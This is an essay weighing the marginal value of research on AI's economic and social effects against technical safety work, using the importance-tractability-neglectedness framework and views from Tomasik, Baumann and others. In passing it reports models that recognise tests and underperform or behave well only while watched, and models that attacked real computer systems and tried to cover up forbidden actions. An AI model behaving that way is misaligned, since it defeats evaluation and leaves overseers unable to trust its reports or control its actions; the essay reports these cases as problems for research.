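# Is research on the economic and social effects of AI worth less at the margin than technical safety work?

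## What is being compared, and what "marginal" means

Research on the consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) falls into two broad groups. Technical safety work studies whether a model does what its developers intend, and how to tell. Economic and social research studies AI's effects on society, including employment, the distribution of income, elections and relations between states. A funder with a fixed budget, or a graduate choosing a career, may care about both but have to pick one, so the practical question is where an additional researcher would do the most good.

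In his 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik suggested that work on the economic and political course of AI may bring lower marginal returns than technical work, because more people already watch general economic and social trends. Whether he was right depends partly on facts, such as how many people work in each area, and partly on definitions. "Economic and political research on AI" covers at least two different activities, and "marginal return" has an exact meaning that people often blur when they discuss important or neglected causes.

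### Three kinds of research

Technical safety work is research on making AI systems behave as intended. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers meant it to have), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a system) and evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has much the same scope. It covers work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out AI policy research.

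One problem on that agenda is how to test models that can tell a test from real use, as some recent ones can. Developers test a new model before release to learn, for instance, whether it could help somebody break into a computer network. A model that recognises the test might perform below its true ability, or behave well during the test and differently afterwards. A solution would be a method for getting useful results anyway, which other researchers could try on a real model.

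General social-effects research is the study of how AI affects jobs, growth, inequality, politics and culture. Economists and social scientists do most of it, and they mostly study present systems. A typical question is which of today's American workers AI threatens most. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a paper in which Manning and Aguirre compared workers' exposure to AI with an index of their capacity to adapt. They found that many highly exposed workers are also well placed to adapt, more than conventional wisdom would suggest. But 7.2 million workers, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt.

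AI strategy research is the study of how the arrival of very powerful AI may unfold economically and politically, and how to respond. It usually concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have little to measure directly, so they rely on formal models, historical comparison and scenarios. For example, Restrepo's model, which Agrawal and colleagues also summarise, considers what happens to wages once machines can match human abilities across the board. In the model, wages may converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate what a worker does. Labour's share of total income then approaches zero, even if people keep some role in the economy. Other strategic questions are political, such as how rival states could avoid an AI arms race.

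People often, and understandably, confuse the last two kinds. The papers by Manning and Aguirre and by Restrepo are both about work and pay, and both appear in the volume that grew out of a September 2025 conference at Stanford, held by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The organisers told economists to assume that very powerful AI exists and to think through what follows. Yet Manning and Aguirre's paper is about the exposure of today's workforce, while Restrepo's is about an economy nobody has yet seen. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the same three organisers, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists nine "grand challenges" for the field, which include economic growth and income distribution as well as safety risks and the dynamics of the transition. A labour economist could work on both kinds of question in the same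 year, with many of the same tools. They differ in the sort of AI the researcher has in mind and the decision that the answer is supposed to inform.

Tomasik's essay contains the same mixture. He was assessing research into the "technological/economic/political dynamics" of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI comes to exceed human abilities. His examples were scenarios by the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which are strategy research on any definition. But as evidence that this research was crowded, he pointed to the much larger group of people who follow economic and social trends in general.

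An older classification avoids this confusion by leaving out general research on social effects. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview from about 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides AI safety research into technical and strategic work. Strategic work covers how society can best prepare for powerful AI and reduce its risks, and Cotton-Barratt included comparing research areas in it. The division suits someone who already cares mainly about advanced AI, but it has no obvious place for an economist measuring how chatbots have affected hiring.

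However the areas are divided, some work fits in more than one. Casper and Mindermann exclude policy research, yet their agenda includes real-world trials of how AI affects users' mental health and a part on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse. A psychologist or sociologist could fairly claim some of that work. Anyone who counts the researchers in each area has to decide where to put it, and the choice can change the count a good deal.

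### Marginal and average value

The marginal return to an area is the value added by one more unit of effort, such as one more researcher for a year. The average value is the total value produced so far divided by the total effort. Suppose ten researchers have together produced results worth 100 units, and an eleventh would raise the total to 103. The average value is 10 units per researcher, but the marginal return is 3. Somebody deciding whether to become the eleventh should consider the marginal return, since the first 100 units will exist whether or not they join.

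The total value of an area of work can be very different from the value of adding one more person to it. Childhood immunisation is among the most valuable things that health services do, but governments and large foundations already pay for a great deal of it, so a new recruit will usually find that others have taken the easiest opportunities. Conversely, the first person to research a modest problem may achieve a great deal.

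Marginal returns can be higher than average ones. If a laboratory needs five people to run its equipment, it produces nothing until the fifth joins, so adding that person accounts for all of its output. Most people who discuss research priorities nevertheless assume diminishing returns, meaning that each additional researcher adds less than the one before, because researchers tend to take the most promising problems first.

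"AI's effect on the economy matters more than any single technical problem" and "one more person should work on a technical problem" can both be true, because the first compares whole areas while the second compares what the next person would add to each.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe the marginal return to a research area directly. A common way to estimate it is to break it into parts that are easier to think about. The best-known scheme of this kind comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 for the grant-making project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that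 form. The names of the factors vary ("scale" for importance, "solvability" for tractability, "uncrowdedness" for neglectedness), but in the quantitative version each is a ratio with definite units:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

The third can equally be put per extra dollar. Multiplying the three gives

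(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase) × (% increase / extra person) = good done / extra person.

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done by one extra person, which is the marginal return.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people work on a problem. Solving 1% of it would be worth 50 units of good, and 1% more effort would solve another 0.02% of it. Adding one person would increase the effort by 0.1%, which would solve another 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002% of the problem. That would be worth 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 units.

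Neglectedness is the percentage increase in people working on a problem when one more joins. If R people already work on it, this is 100/R per cent. The term doesn't imply that anyone has wrongly ignored the problem, although the everyday word does. All three factors must also describe the same problem. Taking importance from "the effect of AI on society" and neglectedness from "people who model the arrival of transformative AI" would produce a large but meaningless number, because those people do only a small part of the work on AI's effect on society.

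According to the EA Forum article, the framework is appropriate where returns diminish, especially where they diminish logarithmically. For constant or increasing returns, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed a more general scheme that replaces neglectedness with a factor they call leverage. Critics object that a count of people is a poor guide to where effort is worth most.

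### The rule for logarithmic returns

Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of total effort adds the same value. Going from 100 researchers to 200 then does as much good as going from 10,000 to 20,000, though the second step takes a hundred times as many more people. Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of research should often follow this pattern, because the difficulty of problems tends to spread over several orders of magnitude. He proposed it for whole fields as a "law of logarithmic returns" that holds approximately, over a reasonable range.

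In symbols, let R be the effort so far and let w be the area's weight, a number that expresses how much is at stake in the area and how readily it yields to work. Then, leaving out the constant,

total value = w × ln(R),

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises by the same amount (about 0.69) whenever its input doubles. One more person takes the effort from R to R + 1, and the total rises by w × ln(1 + 1/R). Unless R is very small, that is almost exactly w/R. With R at 100 the precise figure is 0.00995w and the approximation is 0.01w. The constant makes no difference, since it is the same before and after the newcomer arrives. Hence the rule:

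value added by the next person = w/R.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a common assumption about neglectedness, that the marginal return is inversely proportional to the effort so far. Adding one person to a field of 100 increases its effort by 1%, while adding one to a field of 10,000 increases it by 0.01%. If the two fields have equal weight, the first person adds a hundred times as much as the second.

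The rule is equivalent to the three-factor framework. Neglectedness is 100/R, so multiplying the three factors gives w/R, where w is 100 × importance × tractability. In the invented example above, w is 100 × 50 × 0.02 = 100, and dividing it by 1,000 people again gives 0.1 units. Assuming logarithmic returns means assuming that w stays constant as the field grows, so only R changes.

It also gives a practical way to estimate the weight w. Doubling the effort in an area adds 0.69w, whatever the area's size, so one can estimate how much good a doubling would do and divide by 0.69. Most people find a doubling easier to picture than a single researcher's contribution, but the estimate is still a judgement.

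R stands for effort so far, which strictly means accumulated years of work rather than current headcount. Suppose 100 people have worked in one field for twenty years, and 10,000 people started in another two years ago. The second field has a hundred times as many researchers but only ten times as much accumulated work (20,000 person-years against 2,000). Current headcounts are much easier to find and are a fair substitute when two fields have grown in similar ways, but they are misleading when one field is far older than the other.

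Comparing two areas then means comparing their ratios of weight to effort. If one area has 100 times the effort of the other and 100 times the weight, the next person adds the same amount in either. If it has only 20 times the weight, the next person adds five times as much in the smaller area. If it has 300 times the weight, the next person adds three times as much in the larger area.

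## The case that economic and social questions already have enough attention

In the section of his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk headed "Where to push for maximal impact?", Tomasik listed the advantages and drawbacks of eight projects that altruists might take on, and scored each project out of 10. Work on AI control and "value loading", which means giving an AI system the values its developers want it to have, scored 4. Research on the technological, economic and political dynamics of an AI takeoff scored 3.

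### The scores and the reasons for them

Tomasik gave three drawbacks of research on takeoff dynamics. The subject is broad, and other researchers may do some of the work anyway as they join in over the coming decades. More people follow general economic and social trends than the technical details of AI, so the marginal returns may be lower. Technological progress is probably the greatest influence on history, but it is also one of the more inevitable ones, so it is unclear how much anyone could change.

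The point about inevitability applies to only part of the subject. Tomasik thought values, institutions and social movements can go in many directions depending on what people choose, and the politics of an AI takeoff is largely about institutions. Somebody who studies how rival states could avoid an arms race hopes to change a policy or treaty, which may be possible even if nobody can stop the technology.

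Tomasik also saw advantages in mapping AI scenarios. Many remained unmapped, and the existing ones tended to focus on technical challenges and idealised systems, so they needed more economic and social realism. Elsewhere in the essay he gave an example of such realism, J. Storrs Hall's objection to the idea that a single AI could improve itself until it dominated the world. Hall argued that this AI would have to outpace the entire world economy, and would do much better to specialise and sell its services, as most people do. Tomasik found this one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeover. He also thought research on takeoff dynamics might help steer events towards outcomes that benefit several parties at once.

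In favour of work on control, Tomasik noted that controlled AI seemed more likely to be good than bad, and that extra effort might make a big difference because few people had worked on the problem. The field was small. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the main organisations concerned with such risks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. As an argument against work on control, Tomasik listed the possibility that it would increase suffering.

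That drawback reflects his intended readers. The scores are rough guesses at each project's value for "suffering reducers", people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. A reader who cares more about human survival would give the drawback less weight, and would probably put control further ahead. Even so, a one-point gap between such rough scores is weak evidence about which area should get the next researcher.

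Two other projects scored 10. One was research into whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would lead to more suffering, and the other was safety work to prevent outcomes with vast amounts of suffering, for instance by building systems that would not colonise space even if humans lost control of them. Tomasik thought that the leading figures in AI safety had neglected both because they had other priorities. The first project is strategy research more than engineering, so he was not dismissing non-technical work as a whole.

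### The argument step by step

Tomasik made his point about marginal returns in a single sentence. With the unstated assumptions filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more effort a question has already received, the less one more researcher adds to it.
2. More people follow general economic and social trends than follow the technical details of AI.
3. Following general economic and social trends counts, at least in part, as work on the dynamics of an AI takeoff.
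4. Takeoff dynamics therefore already receive more effort than technical safety does.
5. Takeoff dynamics are not so much more important, or so much easier to make progress on, that this makes up for the difference.
6. So one more researcher adds less by studying takeoff dynamics than by working on technical safety.

Premise 1 is the usual assumption of diminishing returns, and premise 2 was hard to dispute in 2014. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because without it, the number of people who watch unemployment or election results has no bearing on how crowded the study of AI takeoff is.

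The premise is a claim about spillover, the share of work on one question that also counts as progress on another. Let D be the number of people who study takeoff dynamics directly, G the number who follow general trends, and s the spillover from general work to takeoff dynamics. Then

effective effort on takeoff dynamics = D + s × G.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 people study takeoff dynamics, 20,000 follow general trends and 1,000 work on technical safety. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and that takeoff dynamics and technical safety have equal weight. If the general work contributes nothing to takeoff dynamics, the next researcher adds five times as much there as in technical safety. If each person doing general work contributes 4% as much to takeoff dynamics as a specialist, they count as another 800 people, and the next researcher adds the same amount in either area. At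 10%, takeoff dynamics has the equivalent of 2,200 people, and the next researcher adds 2.2 times as much in technical safety.

Tomasik's argument could therefore succeed even if only a few per cent of labour economists' work bears on an AI takeoff, provided there are enough labour economists. But the conclusion can reverse depending on whether that share is 1% or 10%, and he offered no estimate.

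His own list of advantages is a problem for premise 3. If many takeoff scenarios were still unmapped and the existing ones lacked economic realism, then the many people watching economic trends had evidently not been supplying that realism. One could reply that they had done useful groundwork, such as studies of earlier waves of automation, which a specialist could apply to AI fairly quickly.

The premise is more plausible if there is a "soft" takeoff, in which many sectors of society change together as AI gradually improves. Tomasik thought this more likely than a "hard" takeoff, in which one system or group of systems rapidly becomes superintelligent. An economist who tracks automation year after year would observe a soft takeoff as it happened, but might learn very little about a hard one from labour statistics until it was too late to act on them.

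However, the assumption of a soft takeoff, which makes economic and political research look crowded, also makes that research more important by giving it more influence over what happens, and this counts against premise 5. Tomasik wrote that if society as a whole shapes how AI develops, governance, social dynamics and non-technical thinkers will play a large part in the result.

### Problems that attract effort by themselves

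The argument now has a stronger version that depends less on counting everyone who follows the news. It holds that institutions take up problems like job losses and inequality without encouragement from philanthropists.

A version of this argument influenced a major funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, early on. In 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the organization was tentatively less likely to focus on unemployment and inequality than on AI misuse or accidents. He expected the economic harms to be less extreme and to develop gradually, leaving time to respond. He also considered them "somewhat less neglected".

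There are good reasons to expect economic and social questions to attract attention. People who lose their jobs know it, and can complain to a union or a member of parliament. Governments already collect figures on employment and pay, so researchers can start work without building a new data set. Central banks and labour ministries have a duty to understand the job market, whatever is changing it. By contrast, a model that conceals its abilities during a safety test has no obvious victims yet, and voters are unlikely to raise the problem with politicians.

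The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, is already studying AI's economic effects. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, set up five task forces in 2026, including one on how AI and other new technologies will affect productivity and jobs. According to AP's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed’s new task forces evaluating operations* (2026), the leaders of that task force are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. In November Warsh told a conference in San Francisco that Fed staff had begun evaluating scenarios for AI's impact, AP reported. He discussed possibilities including faster growth, widespread job loss and a steep fall in the stock market.

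Economists in the Federal Reserve system are also measuring AI's effects so far. Kaymak (2026), in the Cleveland Fed commentary *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, showed that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster. At the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on investment, prices, employment and productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judged the effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far. An outside researcher studying whether AI is raising American unemployment would therefore be adding to the work of at least two Federal Reserve teams.

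Statistical agencies are also giving these questions more attention. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add questions about AI to its American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*. Participants record what they do over 24 hours, so the results should show when they use AI and for which tasks. The agency has also published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), a guide to how occupations differ in their exposure to AI. A Democratic and a Republican senator have introduced a bill that would require the Labor Department to publish more workforce data.

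Effective altruists have often made the same point in online discussions. One called work on unemployment, bias and misinformation highly valuable, but expected it to be less neglected than work on existential risk because the problems are more visible and closer in time. Another had led research on how exposed different jobs are to AI, and said it had mostly duplicated the work of others. When someone proposed a job-by-job analysis of likely losses, this researcher replied that people had largely done it already. The researcher also described such forecasts as wild guesses, and thought it much harder to work out how society should organise itself once work is no longer central.

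Those comments suggest that the argument is persuasive about measuring exposure, hiring and unemployment, but less so about questions for which no agency yet has figures. Karnofsky treated the two kinds of question differently. In the same essay where he described economic harms as less neglected, he called for more institutions with policy expertise to consider scenarios for transformative AI and how governments and companies should respond.

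Some economists do study such scenarios. Trammell and Korinek modelled an economy in which machines carry out all production, and found that growth would rise dramatically while labour's share of income fell. Automating research and development would speed up the change but might not cause it alone, and wages could rise or fall. This is research on takeoff dynamics, and it uses tools economists developed for other purposes, so the spillover in premise 3 is clearly above zero. The Federal Reserve's scenarios are more modest. In Warsh's best case, as described in Reuters' *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment.

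The argument from visibility also assumes that harm will appear early and slowly enough for institutions to react. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, was not sure it would. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, he said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that rapid change could cause large dislocations.

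Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, gave a further reason for doubt. If AI replaced every American truck driver, he argued, the drivers would find other work, as people have through centuries of automation. To keep them permanently unemployed, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every economically valuable task. Such AI might arrive at about the same time as AI that can do everything scientists and engineers do, or even later, because research requires less manual dexterity and social contact than many low-paid jobs. On this view, anyone who thinks seriously about permanent mass unemployment is already thinking about transformative AI, which supports premise 3. But an institution that waits for mass unemployment to appear in its figures could miss the transition.

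### What has changed since 2014

Tomasik's median estimate put human-level AI about 90 years away, at roughly 2104, and he would have been surprised to see it before the 2060s. In one of his scenarios, digital assistants could match a human personal assistant at most tasks by 2065. AI agents already do much of that work, and a median in the twenty-second century is now very hard to defend. The essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, which he last updated in January 2019, still contains the 90-year figure.

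He also predicted that AI safety would become a mainstream political topic, like nuclear security, within perhaps 25 to 50 years. By February 2015 he had added a note that publicity about AI risk had arrived far sooner than he had imagined.

Faster progress makes some of his reasoning look better. He expected other researchers to take up economic questions over the coming decades, and on jobs and productivity they did so in little more than a decade. But he also doubted that early work on AI policy would have enormous value, partly because "society will pick up the slack" as the topic became more prominent. That assumption is reasonable when human-level AI is 90 years away, since a question nobody studies for the first 30 years can still receive 60 years of work. If human-level AI is ten years away, a five-year delay uses up half the time.

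The case for technical work is also out of date. Tomasik favoured research on control partly because so few people were doing it, but he warned in the same list that it might become a massive area of investment.

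## The case that technical safety work is now the area others will pay for

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent future suffering, shared most of Tomasik's assumptions about AI but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where altruists should work. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) blog, he leaned towards expecting a soft takeoff, fairly long timelines, and advanced AI that resembles an economy more than a single agent. He thought industry and governments might then put large amounts of money and skilled labor into making AI safe. Altruists have few resources by comparison, so they would add less by doing the same work.

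Baumann reasoned that as more industries came to depend on AI, large failures would become dangerous or expensive, and customers or regulators would force developers to prevent them. A sudden shock, which he called an "AI Sputnik moment" after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, might increase funding further. Technical safety could then become a mainstream concern on the scale of climate change.

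Baumann reasons about crowding as Tomasik did, but asks who will pay for the work later rather than who already follows each subject. If large companies will pay for technical work, diminishing returns count against it, and AI policy or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers may be more promising.

### What the value of technical work depends on

Baumann argued that beliefs about the future of AI affect the choice between technical and non-technical work through three intermediate variables. One is whether the control problem, essentially alignment for superintelligent systems, is central to the outcome. It is central if uncontrolled AI is fairly likely by default, and a hard takeoff would make that more likely. But if AI resembles an economy, there is no single agent to control, and steering its technical development may be as difficult as steering industrialisation was. Baumann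 thought that an agent-like superintelligence would probably still emerge eventually, but that earlier systems, by then far more intelligent than people, would do most to shape it, so human researchers could have little direct influence.

The value of an altruist's technical work also depends on how much such work, adjusted for quality, other people will do anyway. Long timelines, a soft takeoff and economy-like AI all suggest that they will do a lot. If AI arrives unexpectedly soon, they will have had less time to do it, so each altruist can make more difference.

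The last factor is how confidently anyone can predict what advanced AI will look like. Engineers need a fairly good model of a system to work out how to make it safe, while people working to improve international cooperation can manage with a rougher one. The Future of Life Institute interview with Cotton-Barratt gives the example that researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for general AI to come from an entirely different design. That worry has since weakened because today's strongest models are deep neural networks, so researchers can experiment on systems that probably resemble the ones they are worried about.

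Timelines now look much shorter than the ones Baumann had in mind. By his reasoning, that should have left technical safety neglected, but companies have started paying for it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens of technical staff earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Some of this work is ordinary computer security, such as protecting the company's models from theft, so not all of these employees should be counted as alignment researchers.

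Baumann was mildly sceptical that technical work on control was the best way to shape AI, but he considered it a reasonable choice, partly because he might be wrong and partly because it encourages AI researchers to take safety seriously. He also said the argument about outside funding does not apply to specific questions that everyone else would neglect, or to the problem that safety techniques may stop working once AI passes some threshold of ability.

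### The shortage of strategy work in 2017

Baumann had the impression that effective altruists were somewhat neglecting non-technical work on AI. Seb Farquhar, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reached a similar view by comparing budgets. His article *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) covers organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Funding for strategy, outreach and policy had grown more slowly than funding for the field as a whole. In 2016 total spending doubled, while budgets for AI strategy grew by about 20%.

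Farquhar's explanation was that the route into technical work is easier to specify and improve. He suggested setting up a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy at an existing university. He thought the field might otherwise later lack guidance for policymakers on long-run strategy, and good communication between safety teams and with other AI researchers.

The figures probably exaggerate how far ahead technical work was. Several leading researchers had moved from non-profits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where Farquhar estimated that a researcher cost roughly $300,000 a year. Such a move could raise a person's recorded cost about tenfold without raising their output as much. He also left out near-term AI policy, which many people from outside the AI safety community were already entering, so the shortage he found was in strategy for very powerful AI. That finding is evidence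 about a tiny field almost a decade ago.

### When outside research replaces a company's own

A newer version of the case, which effective altruists discussed online in 2026, starts from how a company sets its safety budget. It runs as follows:

1. Safety research is commercially useful to an AI company, because it protects the brand and helps to avoid lawsuits and regulation.
2. The company spends on safety until another dollar there brings the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent elsewhere, for instance on making its models more capable.
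3. If outsiders produce safety research that the company would have paid for, the company gains less from its own next dollar of safety spending.
4. It therefore moves money to other uses until the two benefits are equal again.
5. Total safety work rises by less than the outsiders contributed, and perhaps not at all.

In symbols, let T be the amount of safety work that the company would choose to pay for if nobody else did any. Let X be the amount that outsiders do, and let d be the share of X that replaces the company's own work. Then

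company's own work = T − d × X

all safety work = (T − d × X) + X = T + (1 − d) × X.

Suppose T is $100 million, outsiders spend $10 million, and 80% of what they do replaces the company's own work. The company cuts its safety spending to $92 million. Total spending is now $102 million, so the outsiders' $10 million has added only $2 million of safety work. The company can spend the $8 million it saved on something else, possibly on making its models more powerful.

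Suppose the outsiders instead spend the $10 million campaigning for a law that makes developers liable for harm their models cause. If the law passes and raises T from $100 million to $115 million, they have added $15 million of safety work. People call this moving the equilibrium, because the campaign changes how much safety the company wants to buy. The campaign is risky, though, because the law may never pass and technology companies can respond by spending more on lobbying.

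Public concern about AI may also settle into a balance. Alarming incidents make companies, governments and voters demand more safety work. That work prevents some incidents, so people become less concerned and the effort slackens. Research that makes today's models behave better could therefore prevent some of the incidents that would have led to stronger laws. Concern rose after AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the argument's supporters think this gave companies a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety.

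Some supporters go further and suggest that developers should hold back certain safeguards until AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so that smaller failures occur in public first. This plan is dangerous because it relies on someone recognising when AI becomes that powerful. The people harmed by the smaller failures also would not have agreed to take part.

The more modest argument about budgets depends on d, which nobody appears to have measured. If a company fixes its safety budget in advance, or pays little attention to outside research, d is close to zero and the outsiders' work is almost all additional. The value of d can even be negative. A university team that shows a model hiding its abilities during tests has given the developer a new problem, and the developer may hire people to solve it. A company's own research is also not always as good as the outside work it replaces.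 Somebody who cares about the underlying danger may notice that a model has merely learned to pass the company's tests. Anthropic's transfer of staff is evidence that T can rise quickly, but not evidence of how much outside work companies would otherwise have done themselves.

### Problems that remain if alignment succeeds

Even a high d would only make some technical work less valuable. The case for moving into non-technical work also depends on there being important non-technical problems that few others will fund. A company that sells AI has good commercial reasons to make its models follow instructions, but much weaker reasons to study who should be allowed to give those instructions.

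MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, criticise the view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and list the "grand challenges" that would follow. A small group might use AI to seize power over a country. Cheap new weapons, such as drone swarms or engineered pathogens, might spread before anyone has a defence. Governments would have to decide whether digital minds have rights and who may claim resources in space. AI could make public debate much better or much worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems will arise too early to leave to aligned superintelligence.

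Some of the questions also affect technical work directly, because developers need to decide what to align a model with. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Better training methods cannot settle how sure the AI must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

Solving one problem can also make another worse. Combining all work on the most advanced AI into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would make it easier for the project's leaders to seize power. Giving digital minds rights might reduce their incentive to take over by force, but could rule out some alignment techniques. Someone has to study these trade-offs before a government decides, and a researcher who specializes only in alignment may miss them.

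MacAskill and Moorhouse call the broad range of challenges "alarmingly neglected", but they also think that misalignment and engineered pathogens still get too little attention. Their paper therefore supports expanding non-technical work without showing that technical safety has enough researchers.

Another problem, gradual disempowerment, could remain even if every model did as its developers intended. In a 2025 paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described how people could lose influence over the economy, government and culture without any AI seizing power. States and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that reason weakens once AI can fill those roles.

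One of the paper's coauthors later published a list of research projects, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*. The projects include studying how power moved in earlier transitions, such as the decline of the British aristocracy or the East India Company's rule in India, and finding indicators of how much influence people still have. Another is to examine whether property rights would survive, which many existing models simply assume. The coauthor expected that a capable, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. This would make sense if few people had yet taken up the easier projects in the area.

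Even if progress on a question is easy, the answer may not change anything. The list includes the objection that humanity will have natural incentives to solve gradual disempowerment, so it does not deserve effort that could go to other existential risks. Baumann makes the same argument about technical safety. It seems weaker for gradual disempowerment, because the people who would need to act may be the ones who benefit from the change. For instance, a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes might not want to restore that dependence. Other critics find the idea unclear, and one commenter on the list could not construct a version that both made sense and matched the paper's claims.

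80,000 Hours' career guide *Macrostrategy research* makes a more general case for this kind of work. Macrostrategy is research into which large problems and opportunities humanity faces, how to rank them and what sort of future to aim for. It overlaps heavily with AI strategy research, and 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on the part relevant to AI. To show that the work can matter, the guide notes that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pioneered the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and that Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda.

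The guide covers selected successes and doesn't count the ideas that led nowhere. It does list the field's drawbacks. There are few jobs, researchers can seldom check conclusions about systems that do not exist yet, and abstract findings are hard to turn into policy. Those drawbacks may partly explain why so few people do the work. Under the rule that the next person adds w/R, where w is the field's weight and R is the effort so far, a small R makes the field look attractive, but w is also small if progress is slow and hard to recognise.

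Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect much slower social change than MacAskill and Moorhouse do, but they also support work beyond alignment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, however quickly its abilities improve. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and describe resilience, which is society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse and recover from them, as "the most neglected component today". They emphasise resilience partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so criminals could use other models even if companies such as Anthropic and Google align their own.

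Kapoor and colleagues made the claim about neglect while announcing a new research organisation that will work on resilience, among other subjects, and they gave no count to support it. Still, their agreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is significant because the two groups disagree about much else. Someone can think that society needs other defences besides alignment without expecting a century of progress in a decade.

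### The research that companies may leave undone

The case against technical work relies on a weak assumption, that companies will fund the right kind. They have a commercial reason to fund safety research that makes their products easier to sell, which may leave few people working on some of the hardest problems. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard finds AI companies surprisingly diligent at mapping the risks of their systems, but argues that their priorities leave some "orphan risks" without proper attention.

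Recent changes in interpretability research show how company priorities can shift. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term programme to understand fully how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could measure progress.

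Neither team gave profit as its reason. Google DeepMind's team said it was choosing problems that matter for whether very advanced AI goes well. Lindsey pointed out that newer models write down less of their reasoning, so developers can rely less on reading it to catch problems. Anthropic also needed to investigate why its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These are urgent problems, and a team with no commercial interests might have made the same choice. Even so, two leading companies have shifted researchers away from the long-term programme, so an outsider who continues it is now less likely to duplicate their work.

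Lindsey also reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for the argument about budgets because customers mostly see a model in familiar situations. A company can greatly improve its behaviour there, and collect most of the commercial benefit, without knowing what the model will do in situations it wasn't trained for. Companies have some reason to care about unfamiliar situations, because an agent that breaks into somebody else's network can be very costly. But the most dangerous situations may arise only when AI is much more powerful, and by then a failure could come too late for customers or regulators to respond. Baumann makes an exception for this kind of case, in which techniques stop working past some threshold.

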